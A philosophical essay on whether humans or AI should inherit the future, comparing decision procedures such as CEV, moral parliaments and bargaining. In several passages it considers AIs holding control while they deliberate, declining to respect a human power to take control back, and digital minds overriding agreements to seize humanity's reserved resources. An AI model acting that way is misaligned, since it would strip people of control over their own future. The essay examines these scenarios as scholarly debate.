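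Another reply is that if you would care about something after ideal reflection, you have a reason to care about it now, just as someone about to drink poison by mistake has a reason to stop. The poison is an easy case because the drinker already wants to live. But the inhabitants of Earth may not already want anything that galaxy Joe's mirrors, or a sky full of unfamiliar minds, would give them.

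The essay also considers people who don't believe in moral facts and fear that reflection would make their values more coherent than they want. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires coherence, they should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy won't insist on it. This overlooks the possibility that the AIs will value coherence because their trainers rewarded it. The examiners might not notice, especially if they were philosophers who also valued coherence.

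### Who has control while the AIs reflect

In MacAskill's 2018 arrangement, AIs do the reflecting but people still judge the arguments, so the arrangement doesn't by itself grant control succession. In the one Bentham's Bulldog recommends, the AIs both judge and act, so they already have control by the time they consider who should have it. They might decide that humans should largely run their own affairs, but the AIs would still be the ones deciding. Experiential succession would remain undecided, since the AIs could fill distant space with humans, digital minds or both.

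Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that does millions of years' worth of human reflection in an hour and reaches a verdict very different from ours. Requiring society to obey it would be illiberal, but if the AI can only defend its proposals in public, it may persuade nobody, or it might persuade people too easily. Voters who approve every proposal because they can't follow the reasoning have only nominal control. A useful sign of real control would be that they sometimes reject a proposal and the rejection is upheld.

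The reflection also takes only an hour. Many arguments can accumulate in that time, but human values have no time to drift and human officials don't get extra millennia in office. A fast reflection therefore doesn't give the humans who govern in the meantime the advantage that a slow one does.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handoff reversible through a legal process, like a constitutional convention, for humans to take power back. If they did so at a rate of 1 per cent a century, and handed power over again at the same rate, each side would govern about half the time in the long run. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that keeping humans in power, with a possible handoff later, is safer than giving AIs power that may later return to humans, since humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. That is fair, but the legal process works only if the AIs respect it. Their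 respect for it would matter most when they believed humans were about to make a terrible mistake, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans should not have a veto in such cases.

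## Whose views go in and how they are combined

Bentham's Bulldog would put AIs in charge and, if there are no moral facts, have them follow a compromise between the theories humans would hold after reflection. Someone would first have to tell the AIs whose reflection counts and how to combine many conclusions into one decision. Changing either instruction can reverse the verdict on whether humans or AI should inherit the future, even if everyone's conclusions stay the same.

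### An AI that asks humanity

CEV is the best-known attempt to write such instructions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would say that Fred really wants box B, extrapolating his volition a very short distance.

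CEV would have an AI do this for everyone alive, on much harder questions. The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, then work out how that person would change if they knew more, thought faster and had a chance to become more like the person they wish they were. The models would also influence one another, because people grow up among other people.

The AI would act where the results agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than causing it. If extrapolated humanity were split over digital heirs, it could then more easily stop the AI from creating a civilization of them than order the AI to create one. That would favour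 humans, who are already here. But Yudkowsky reconsidered before finishing the essay. Rules that demand broad agreement are hard to replace, so he moved them out of the AI's starting instructions and treated them as something a good society might choose later.

Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as a starting point, which extrapolated humanity could replace with a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing. One of his aims was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". Still, an AI carrying out CEV would have more power than any government. He also thought it shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, in case they stopped working out their own philosophies. Someone who objects to control succession may not be reassured that an AI is acting on her extrapolated wishes if it won't explain its reasoning to her.

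### Why only humans

Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans now alive and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals at the start. We might be wrong that they matter, and if we are right, extrapolated humans will see this and protect them anyway. Other mammals' extrapolated preferences might also be strange enough that we would regret including them. Finally, people can agree in advance to include every living human and so avoid fighting over the AI, while excluding animals doesn't risk such a fight because they can't take part in one.

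The last reason works less well against digital minds. A capable digital mind could protest, bargain or refuse to cooperate, so a boundary drawn to keep the peace would have to change once such minds had any power. Arbital also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't protest. It would be unkind to ignore living people, they will be present in the future the AI creates, and their relatives might object. Digital minds that already existed would also be present in that future.

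The first reason depends on extrapolated humans being kind, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure they would be. He worried that 80 per cent of people might be selfish at heart. They could vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture sentient minds, since the voters themselves would lose nothing. In 2004 he thought designers should not write protections against this into the AI. At most, they could appoint a "Last Judge" with the power to switch the machine off after looking at the outcome.

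In the version on Arbital, the AI would also separately extrapolate the people who helped to build it and let them accept or reject humanity's verdict as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors rejected that verdict too, the AI would shut down. Engineers and investors who wanted digital heirs could not impose them, but they could block a verdict that excluded digital minds.

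Extrapolated humanity might also approve of a comforting lie, such as an assurance that our digital replacements are happy when nobody knows whether they feel anything. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would treat honesty and lawfulness as limits that even an extrapolated wish can't override. Their rule would prevent anyone from winning consent to replacement with such a lie, but it doesn't settle whether humans or AI should inherit the future.

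### Everyone who can suffer

Suppose the first company to build a superintelligence extrapolated only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. The executive or the men might, on reflection, care about everybody equally, but few of the people left out would want to rely on that. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that CEV makes animals and digital minds rely on humans in the same way, and that humans are less likely to come to care about them equally. Moret's alternative, Sentientist CEV, extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings and includes anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

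The main argument for counting the wishes of animals and digital minds is that it could prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. A spacefaring civilization might spread wildlife to other planets, or run detailed simulations of history whose inhabitants suffer. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable because they are easy to copy, nobody has to keep stopping them from escaping, and people can tell themselves that the machines probably feel nothing. Moret thinks an AI that had to count the victims' own wishes would almost certainly stop this.

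The obvious objection is that human values already cover other beings. If people would want to protect digital minds after enough reflection, CEV will protect them, and if people wouldn't, it is unclear what right a programmer has to overrule them. Moret replies that the same argument would justify extrapolating only the chief executive's values. The human record is also not reassuring, because people cause farmed animals immense suffering for the small benefit of a preferred taste. This reply is strong on protection from cruelty but weaker on inheritance, because a being can have a claim not to be tortured without having an equal claim to decide who inherits the future.

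In Moret's proposal, future beings count only once they exist. At each moment, the AI serves the beings who exist at that moment, and they decide whom to create, knowing that any newcomers will also count. If the AI instead had to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, it could pursue that goal by creating trillions of minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, which there already are.

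This rule may produce fewer digital heirs than expected, because giving newcomers a vote can make people less willing to create them. Extrapolated humans would foresee that 80 billion digital minds could outvote them, and might decide not to create any. Under ordinary CEV, they could create the same minds and keep all the votes.

However, animals would count from the start, and the result depends on how much weight each gets. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human, so if ants are sentient and every vote is equal, ants would decide the outcome. Extrapolation would presumably change what an ant wants, but nobody knows how. Moret accepts that some extrapolated animals may have strange preferences, but thinks this is much less dangerous than excluding them.

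Moret presents all this as a strong but not conclusive reason for Sentientist CEV. An AI that cared about digital minds but misread their feelings could spread suffering through space without noticing it, and pushing for the proposal could provoke a backlash that left animals and digital minds worse off. Moret also addresses a separate worry that extrapolated volitions would want to kill everyone and start afresh, calling that view "highly implausible and nowhere seriously defended". But Shiller had already defended a gradual replacement in which nobody is killed, and extrapolated volitions might accept that even if they rejected killing everyone.

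### Counting 88 billion votes

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds. After an AI has extrapolated everyone's views, 90 per cent of each group still prefer heirs of their own kind, and 10 per cent prefer heirs of the other kind.

| Who votes | Support for human heirs |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 90% |
| Every mind, with one vote each | 17% |
| Humans and digital minds as two groups of equal weight | 50% |
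| Every mind, but copies share their original's vote | About 90% |

If every human and digital mind gets one vote, human heirs receive 15.2 billion of the 88 billion votes, with 7.2 billion from humans and 8 billion from digital minds. Everyone holds the same views in each row of the table, yet the result ranges from a large majority for human heirs to a large majority against them.

The last row assumes that the 80 billion are copies of a few thousand originals. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, as we would surely insist if humans could clone themselves before an election. The digital minds would then have only a few thousand votes between them. Sharing votes is sensible for copies made yesterday, but copies that have lived apart for twenty years may have no more in common than sisters do. If the law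 treated one copy in twenty as a separate person, there would be 4 billion digital votes and support for human heirs would fall to 63 per cent.

Whether equal weight for the two groups is a fair compromise depends on the reason for counting two groups. If the digital minds belonged to nine distinct kinds and each kind had the same weight as humanity, support for human heirs would drop to 18 per cent, almost as low as if every individual had one vote.

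The date of the vote also matters. If each human and each digital mind has one vote, human heirs lose their majority as soon as digital minds outnumber humans. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would pass 8 billion in 13 months, so delaying the vote by about a year could reverse the result.

All four rows take the digital minds' preferences as given, but the makers of those minds could shape their preferences. If they had designed the minds so that 90 per cent preferred human heirs, one vote each would give human heirs 90 per cent of the vote. Companies that want to sell agreeable assistants might do this without thinking about succession.

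### An AI that reflects on its own values

A simpler procedure consults only one AI, gives it more knowledge and time, and accepts its conclusions. If the AI shares our values, it is reflecting on our behalf. Paul Christiano has asked the harder question of when an AI that doesn't share them would still be a good successor, one to which we could reasonably hand the universe. We might be glad for such an AI if it flourished on its own terms.

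If an AI starts with odd goals, reflection may remove the contradictions between them but leave the goals odd. Its verdict on succession is worth something to us if it started close enough to our values, or if its own life and the lives it would create are valuable for reasons we can recognize.

Yudkowsky has long argued that value is fragile. Two sets of goals can agree on everyday choices, yet if a superintelligence pursues one to the limit, the result may be worthless by the standards of the other. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith points out that much of this argument applies to humans too. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include endless repetition of one perfect experience and a life spent inside a machine that simulates happiness, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be quite content with either. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering,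 give similar advice about charity and medicine, but with unlimited power the former would fill the universe with bliss and the latter would empty it.

People might still converge if they all reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls the claim that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. Many human values also favor particular people. Bob wants good things for his family and Sally wants them for hers, and more reflection may only make them better at pursuing these aims.

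Carlsmith's argument weakens one common reason for preferring human heirs, that they would carry on our values. A future run by the descendants of people you can't stand might suit you less than one run by a thoughtful machine. He still thinks a great many humans, given such power, would do far better than a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

Today's AI systems may also start closer to us than the ones Yudkowsky imagined in 2004. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that the most powerful systems learned by imitating human language and already understand, for example, why a cleaner should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. This is encouraging for everyday requests, but it is much weaker evidence about succession, because systems that agree with us in ordinary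 cases could still disagree wildly with us about what to do with a galaxy.

Carlsmith thinks the trouble comes largely from imagining a single agent in charge of everything. People with different values already live together because none of them can impose their own. A reader of the essay adds that ordinary population growth surrounds each of us with people who don't share our values, but that few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people. The reader also doubts that a world of 80 billion agents, nine tenths of them AIs, would be worse from a selfish standpoint than one of 8 billion humans, provided the AIs weren't warlike and didn't band together against us. If the reader is right, humans could be heavily outvoted and still do well, as long as the majority didn't get to decide everything.

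### Turning many verdicts into one

Leibo and colleagues object that CEV treats moral disagreement as a misunderstanding that more thought would clear up. In their view, societies hold together despite lasting disagreements because they have courts, legislatures and shared habits for settling disputes. CEV's defenders can answer that the AI would leave people alone where they disagree with each other. But on succession, leaving people alone also decides the outcome, since whoever already controls the resources will keep them. A designer needs a rule for disagreement and must specify what happens if the rule produces no answer.

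As a test, suppose Bentham's Bulldog's parliament of total, person-affecting and critical-level views must choose between four uses of the universe's resources. "Crowd" creates vast numbers of digital minds whose lives are barely worth living. "Crowd with reserve" does the same but keeps 0.01 per cent of the resources for people who already exist. "Bliss with reserve" keeps the same reserve and spends the rest on fewer, much happier digital minds. "Humans" gives existing people everything.

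The table shows how each bloc rates each option, with 100 as the best score. Scores are rounded where rounding makes no difference.

| Option | Total view (50%) | Person-affecting (30%) | Critical-level (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Crowd with reserve | 99.99 | 90 | −100 |
| Bliss with reserve | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Humans | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The 1 in the third row follows Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests that if the best way to increase total welfare is to create many lives of low quality, the best world on a critical-level theory might have about 1 per cent of the value possible on the total view. The 90s are Shulman and Bostrom's guess about how satisfied ordinary people would be with a very small share. The other scores are only illustrative.

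Under plurality voting, Crowd wins with 50 per cent of first choices. It is one vote short of a strict majority, so in a parliament split in exactly these proportions, the rule for ties could decide who inherits the universe.

Another method is to maximize expected value across theories by multiplying each theory's score for an option by the share of members who hold that theory, then adding the results. Crowd with reserve gets 57, Bliss with reserve gets 47.5, and Crowd and Humans get 30 each. These totals depend on scoring every theory on the same scale, from its best outcome down. A supporter of the total view may say that far more is at stake on her theory than on the others. If her scores counted more than 5,400 times as much, the method would drop even the reserve.

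Bostrom's version of a moral parliament lets members save their influence for the issues they care about most. In Arbital's example, people who care strongly about animals might protect them even if most humans were indifferent. Here the person-affecting bloc cares mainly about the reserve, so it could offer its votes on everything else in exchange for it. If the total-view bloc accepts, it loses 0.01 points and the two blocs form a majority of 80 per cent. The likely result is again Crowd with reserve, which the critical-level members regard as a catastrophe.

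A veto protects them, but then nearly everything depends on what happens if nobody agrees.

| If any bloc uses its veto | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing people keep everything | Humans |
| A conflict destroys the resources | Bliss with reserve |
| Crowd goes ahead | Crowd |

In the first row, the person-affecting bloc already has its favourite outcome and will reject every alternative. In the last row, the total-view bloc will reject even the reserve, because it would lose a hundredth of a point. The blocs reach a deal only when they would otherwise lose everything, because Bliss with reserve is the only option that every bloc strictly prefers to nothing. A veto combined with present ownership is the only arrangement here that keeps the universe for humans, apart from some ways of settling a tied vote. It does so whatever the other 70 per cent of members think.

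Bargaining is more flexible because the blocs can divide the resources. The best-known formula, from the mathematician John Nash, takes each side's gain over the default, raises it to the power of that side's weight and maximizes the product. Leave aside the small reserve and let *t* be the share of resources that goes to the barely happy crowd, with the rest going to the blissful few. The total view then scores 99*t* + 1 and the critical-level view 100 − 200*t*. If failure to agree destroys everything, so that the default is worth 0 to each bloc, they should maximize

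(99*t* + 1)^0.5 × (100 − 200*t*)^0.2,

which gives *t* ≈ 35 per cent.

Suppose that if the blocs fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator, with each bloc's chance proportional to its size. The lottery's expected score is 50.2 points for the total view and −30 for the critical-level view. Subtracting these from the two views' scores before maximizing raises *t* to about 61 per cent, which nearly doubles what the crowd gets, even though the members, their theories and the formula are unchanged.

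The lottery was part of Bostrom's original parliamentary proposal. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a serious flaw in it. Suppose 1 per cent of members would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the other members expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the whole universe in exchange for a promise not to build hell. A small faction of cruel humans or cruel machines could inherit everything this way.

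Bargaining also requires deciding how much weight each side gets. Shulman and Bostrom discuss methods that give every agent an equal say, and point out that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Weights based on power avoid that problem but come "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Humans have nearly all the power now, so an early bargain would favour them, but power will shift, and a bargain made after digital minds run the economy might leave humans with whatever the digital minds chose to give.

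### Almost everything for one side

Reserves like the one in the parliament come from a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom propose between humans and super-beneficiaries. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the human share would be 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today.

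The compromise looks good to both sides if neither is sure of winning. Suppose humans have a probability *q* of getting everything, and super-beneficiaries get everything otherwise. A human who rates the compromise at 90 out of 100 should accept it if *q* is below 90 per cent, and a supporter of the total view should accept it if *q* is above 0.01 per cent. Most reasonable forecasts fall between those limits, where both sides gain. People who are confident that humans can keep control permanently have less reason to accept.

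The figure of 90 per cent depends on human wishes being fairly easy to satisfy. Wishes for a long life, a large house and safe grandchildren probably are, but someone who wants the distant galaxies to belong to humanity might rate the compromise at 0.01 out of 100. A commenter on Arbital points out that many people have preferences about the whole world as well as their own lives, and that such preferences conflict however large the world's resources become. The second panel might therefore refuse a compromise that the first would find nearly perfect.

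Both sides also have a strong interest in preventing misery. A human society can flourish without creating minds that suffer more than any human could, and the total view counts such suffering as an enormous loss. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include measures against such suffering in the deal, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

The deal will be harder to keep than to make. Once digital minds have 99.99 per cent of the resources and most of the votes, they could change the property laws and take the rest. On the total view this would be right, because they would produce far more welfare with the remaining 0.01 per cent than humans would. Humans might also break the deal first, while they are still strong enough, by refusing to create the super-beneficiaries they promised.

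Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare the protection humans would receive to the support that societies already give to expensive minorities, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But the people who protect white rhinos have not had to pass on that commitment through thousands of generations. If a new generation of digital minds replaced the old one every week, and each had a one in a thousand chance of dropping the arrangement, the arrangement would have about a 50% chance of lasting 13 years.

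It is also uncomfortable to build the other party to a contract so that it will agree. Many people would object to parents who altered their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave the matter to chance. A well-designed digital mind might also have no suppressed desires that conflict with its loyalty. Even so, a digital mind that reflected for long enough would learn why it was so fond of humans. It might not mind, just as people don't mind realizing that they love their home town mainly because they grew up there. Or it might react like Carlsmith's Betty, who would give up her cause if she found she had adopted it to impress a friend.

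## Whether any procedure is neutral between humans and AI

Under plausible assumptions, most procedures for deciding who should inherit the future favor either humans or AI. People can wonder whether any such procedure is good or merely convenient for those who chose it, just as a digital mind that learns why it is so fond of humans may wonder about the values its makers gave it. A designer therefore needs a reason for her choice that supporters of the losing side would not dismiss at once. Philosophers have argued for two decades about where such a reason could come from.

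### Why improve the judge?

David Enoch pointed out in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that someone who relies on a watch has good reason to charge its battery and clean its mechanism only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as a new one, and repairing it would be pointless.

The comparison challenges anyone who thinks an improved judge's verdict makes an answer correct. They can't say that better-informed people are better at detecting which future is good, because on this view there is nothing to detect until those people react. Enoch considered other reasons for improving the judge. One is that idealizing may give more plausible answers than asking people as they are, but he thought a theory needs more support than that, since many rival theories could also give plausible answers.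 Another is that people try to imagine their options vividly before they trust their own desires. Enoch replied that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is a truth about value to discover.

Sobel answered that the judge can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she has imagined, and the real one would be different. Her friends can inform her, so that her desire responds to the real marriage, without having any view about whom she ought to marry. A panellist who pictures the digital future as rows of humming cabinets, or as heaven, has the same problem.

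Sobel also doubts that philosophers favoured full information to get the answers they wanted, because critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of full information, but it does little to defend the other choices made in designing a procedure. Anyone can roughly predict what a judge who counts only welfare will say about happy minds that need few resources, so a designer who wanted digital minds to inherit the future would know to choose that judge.

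In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again pointed out that these philosophers usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. Sobel had defended privileging informed desires over ignorant ones, but only for questions about what is good for a person. Even if his defense succeeds, it doesn't explain why impartial reactions should outrank loyal ones, or why a verdict reached after a thousand years should outrank one reached after ten.

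The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory (one that bases a person's good on her attitudes). He argues that subjectivism fundamentally requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, subjectivists are justified in idealizing. But knowing that some idealization is necessary isn't enough for a designer to choose between empathy and impartiality.

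One could also refuse to idealize at all. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends this approach for theories of well-being, against the worry that people who have adjusted to oppression want too little. It argues that using ideal conditions to erase or replace such preferences is a mistake. This approach would still favour someone in decisions about succession. If only living people were consulted, it would favour humans, since the public strongly dislikes handing over to AI. If digital minds were also consulted, it would favour whoever had designed their preferences, because it would take at face value the contentment of a mind built to be content with very little.

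In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen gives a different reason to improve the judge. People who act on uncorrected feelings get into trouble by their own standards, and may end up with ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage. People learn to trust certain points of view because these reliably keep them out of trouble. This doesn't require an independent truth about value, just as people can agree to drive on the same side of the road without believing it is the correct side.

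Different kinds of value call for different judges. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly and treats her assistants badly. A good critic would admire her and a good moral judge would not, and neither would be mistaken. Similarly, a galaxy full of beautiful machines might deserve a critic's admiration and still be wrong to build.

For moral questions, Kauppinen suggests the standpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator, because people who follow only their own partial feelings end up in constant conflict. This is a good reason for impartiality between humans and digital minds that already live together, but a much weaker one for impartiality toward minds that nobody has created, since nobody is in conflict with them. The argument therefore supports sharing the world with digital minds more clearly than letting them replace humans.

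### Where a justification could come from

A designer still has to defend her procedure against its rivals. Carlsmith considers whether she could defend it without relying on anyone's attitudes, or by appealing either to people's actual attitudes or to those they would have after idealization. He finds problems with all three options.

An idealization procedure would be easier to check if people were like a simple robot whose goal was written in one place in its software. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal was still the same. Human values are a tangle of conflicting wishes, habits and principles. The procedure is supposed to turn them into a verdict, but there is no original statement of them to check that verdict against.

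Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't rely on attitudes. A fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world, so she has no reason to wait for more information before deciding. But her wishes may still conflict, and a designer who tells her how to resolve them brings in the designer's own values. Even calling a reaction biased is difficult if there is no correct reaction to compare it with.

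Carlsmith discusses a formal test for telling persuasion from manipulation, under which a method is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. The test sensibly rules out an AI so persuasive that it could have won the vote for either side. However, Carlsmith notes that people would also have loved a different home town or family if they had grown up with one. A mother would probably have become just as devoted to another baby if the hospital had given her one. A designer who applied the test strictly would therefore exclude her devotion as well as the AI's speeches, and the panel would have one less reason to prefer human heirs.

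The designer could instead ask people which procedure they trust. Suppose Maria thinks that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, but badly wants her great-grandchildren to be human. If she chooses a procedure that removes any desire she would rather not have, it will remove her wish for human descendants because of her opinion about prejudice. Carlsmith asks why her opinion should override her wish, when both are hers. She might notice how much she wants human descendants and just as reasonably decide that she was wrong to call the wish a prejudice.

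People can also be torn between procedures, or choose differently depending on what they read recently or even what they ate that day. Some will choose badly. For example, someone might trust only a procedure that never exposes him to evidence that machines can feel. If people's actual attitudes are the final authority on procedures, nobody has grounds to call his choice a mistake.

Saying that someone would choose differently if they were wiser requires a standard of wisdom, which the idealization procedure was supposed to provide. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect.

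Choosing a procedure that people approve of after going through it does not escape the circle, because such approval is too easy to arrange. Looking back, members of an impartial panel will probably be glad they set aside their loyalties, and members of an attached panel will probably be glad they kept theirs. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led her to what she now considers the only worthwhile aim. Disapproval is more informative, because it would be foolish to rely on the verdict of a panel whose members complained that their method had misled them.

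Adding supervision only postpones the difficulty. Ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, while ten more spent a thousand years checking each step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Wherever the designer stops, someone can ask whether more thought would have shown that she should have continued.

### Ignoring labels and evening the odds

People who call a procedure neutral may mean that it ignores the labels "human" and "AI", that it favours neither heir in advance, that both sides could accept it, or that many other procedures give the same result.

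A procedure is label-neutral if the same beings still win after the words "human" and "AI" are swapped in the panel's briefing papers. The figures for welfare, cost and population stay attached to the same beings. A rule that counts human welfare ten times as heavily fails this test, because swapping the words gives the extra weight to different beings.

Very different procedures pass this test. A spectator who adds up welfare passes, and will favour whoever gets more welfare from the available resources. A rule that lets any thriving civilization continue also passes, and favours whoever is already there. A rule that lets panellists prefer their own kind favours whoever is deliberating, but it passes too, because swapping the words "human" and "AI" in their papers doesn't change who the panellists are.

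Outcome neutrality means that an informed outsider can't tell beforehand which heir will win. It conflicts with label neutrality whenever the heirs differ in something the procedure takes into account. Suppose the panel adds up welfare, and everyone knows that digital minds produce a thousand times as much of it from the same resources. To make the contest even, the designer would have to divide digital welfare by a thousand. She would then have to specify whose welfare to divide, either by using the label or by finding a description that happens to fit only digital minds.

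She could avoid labels by permitting loyalty to one's own kind, but this gives the advantage to whichever kind sits on the panel, and for now only humans can. A panel with equal numbers of loyal humans and loyal digital minds would be evenly matched, but to appoint it she would have to sort the candidates by kind, which requires labels again.

Tossing a coin fully satisfies both requirements, since it ignores labels and favours neither humans nor AI. But it does this by ignoring every reason for preferring one future to another. A procedure that responds to reasons can't guarantee that it will favour neither side, because the reasons may turn out to favour one.

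Whether a procedure is outcome-neutral also depends on how much the outsider knows. If nobody knew whether digital minds would need fewer resources than humans to stay happy, nobody could predict the verdict of a panel that adds up welfare. A convincing engineering report could make that verdict predictable without any change to the panel's instructions, but it would be odd to say that the report had made the panel unfair.

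Label neutrality is therefore worth having, but a label-neutral procedure can still strongly favor humans or AI. Outcome neutrality is often not worth having, though designers can still treat a predictable outcome as a warning. If someone can predict the verdict without knowing anything about what the heirs' lives would be like, the verdict probably comes mostly from the procedure's instructions.

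### What both sides could accept

Larry Page and Elon Musk argued over whether preferring humans is a prejudice. Both could probably still have accepted that a panel deciding the question should hear only true statements, that nobody may threaten its members, and that each side may answer the other's arguments. A procedure is neutral in its justification if each side could accept the reasons for it without first giving up its own view.

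Both sides could accept Sobel's defence of information, because neither wants to win through a mistake about what the futures would be like. They could also accept Kauppinen's appeal to avoiding conflict, as long as both would rather live in peace than fight. But they disagree about whether the designer should let the panel prefer humans for being human, which is what Page and Musk quarrelled about.

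The panel itself could first vote on whether to allow loyalty to humanity. But its members would bring their existing attitudes to that vote, and people would argue instead about who should be on the panel.

Acceptance can also show little when it rests on mistaken expectations. Two neighbours in a boundary dispute may both welcome an arbitrator because each has heard that she is sympathetic to his case. If each puts his chance of winning at 70 per cent, the forecasts add up to 140 per cent, so at least one is too optimistic. Better information about the arbitrator might end the agreement. For their consent to show much, both sides should know which way the procedure is likely to tilt and accept it anyway.

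Future digital minds also have a stake in succession because they would have to live with the result, but none of them can accept or reject anything now. A designer can ask what they could reasonably accept, but the answer depends on what she imagines they would want, and their makers can shape what they want. Justification that satisfies both Page and Musk may therefore be neutral between two human opinions about AI but not between humans and AI.

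### A tilt toward the truth

Realists believe that some futures are better than others whatever anyone thinks, so they have no reason to object to a procedure just because it tends to favour humans or AI. A thermometer that usually shows higher readings in July than in January isn't biased toward July. If a universe of happy digital minds really would be better, a good procedure ought to favour it, and the defenders of humanity would have no right to an even contest.

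The reply is sound, but both sides can use it, because setting aside attachments could remove a distortion or hide something real. To find out which, a realist needs a way to check the procedure without presupposing the answer, like the boiling-water test that helps people trust thermometers.

Researchers could test the procedures against history by asking, for example, what deliberators following each one would have concluded about slavery if they had known only what people knew in 1750. But whoever chooses the test cases can predict which procedure will score higher. Impartial procedures will do well on a list of groups that people wrongly excluded, while attached procedures may do better on a list of grand schemes that broke up families and villages for the sake of a better society.

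History has also settled too few moral questions to test a procedure reliably. Suppose researchers agreed on ten such questions. A procedure that is right only 60 per cent of the time would still get eight or more right about one time in six. And people today would mark the answers using the same mixture of principles and attachments that the test was meant to assess.

Agreement between independent judges would be better evidence. If a machine that had learned nothing from humans reached the same conclusion about succession as our best philosophers, the agreement would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence. The AI systems of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so their agreement with us is weaker evidence. Their disagreement might be more informative, provided that it didn't come from the companies that trained them.

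Some philosophers doubt that an independent standard exists. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses an argument by Sharon Street about communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties. Street holds that no standard outside both communities' attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is right. Williamson asks why both communities couldn't be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and the comments defend his 2025 book on this point.

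Humans and digital minds could both be right about which future would be good if they meant different things by "good", but this would be little help to a panel. Suppose humans used the word for whatever allows creatures like us to flourish, while digital minds used it for whatever contains the most pleasure. Each group could truly say that a future belonging to its own kind would be good, and the panel would still have to decide which kind of goodness should determine who inherits the universe.

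### An open choice

Anti-realists reply that if no fact about value exists apart from our attitudes, choosing a procedure is itself a value judgment, and the honest thing is to make that judgment openly. According to Sobel, Enoch left room for a similar reply by conceding that his challenge is not a problem for philosophers who admit that the ordinary idea of value is confused and offer idealization as a replacement.

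Carlsmith develops the thought in a way he compares to existentialism. He treats idealized selves as advisers, and a person has to decide which of them to listen to. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it.

Carlsmith also argues that even an ideal judge has to choose at some point. A panel that had all the information there is could still ask what it should do about succession. Its members would learn nothing from the answer "whatever a fully informed panel would do", because they would be that panel. They would have no one better placed to consult, so they would have to decide for themselves.

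Koons (2003) warns in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* that our emotional nature is contingent, and that other rational creatures, or even other humans, need not share it. If emotional reactions make things right or wrong, what is right may vary with who reacts. Digital minds could be the first rational creatures we meet whose emotions differ greatly from ours, and their designers may be able to choose from a wide range of emotions to give them.

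Anti-realism may also give people less licence to favour their own kind than they expect. Manne and Sobel examine Enoch's claim that a person may stand her ground in a factual dispute but not in a conflict of mere preference. An engineer who knows that a bridge is unsafe shouldn't agree to half the repairs to please a colleague, but a couple who want different holidays should compromise. If wanting human heirs is only a preference, the people who hold it seem to owe the other side a compromise, perhaps dividing the galaxies.

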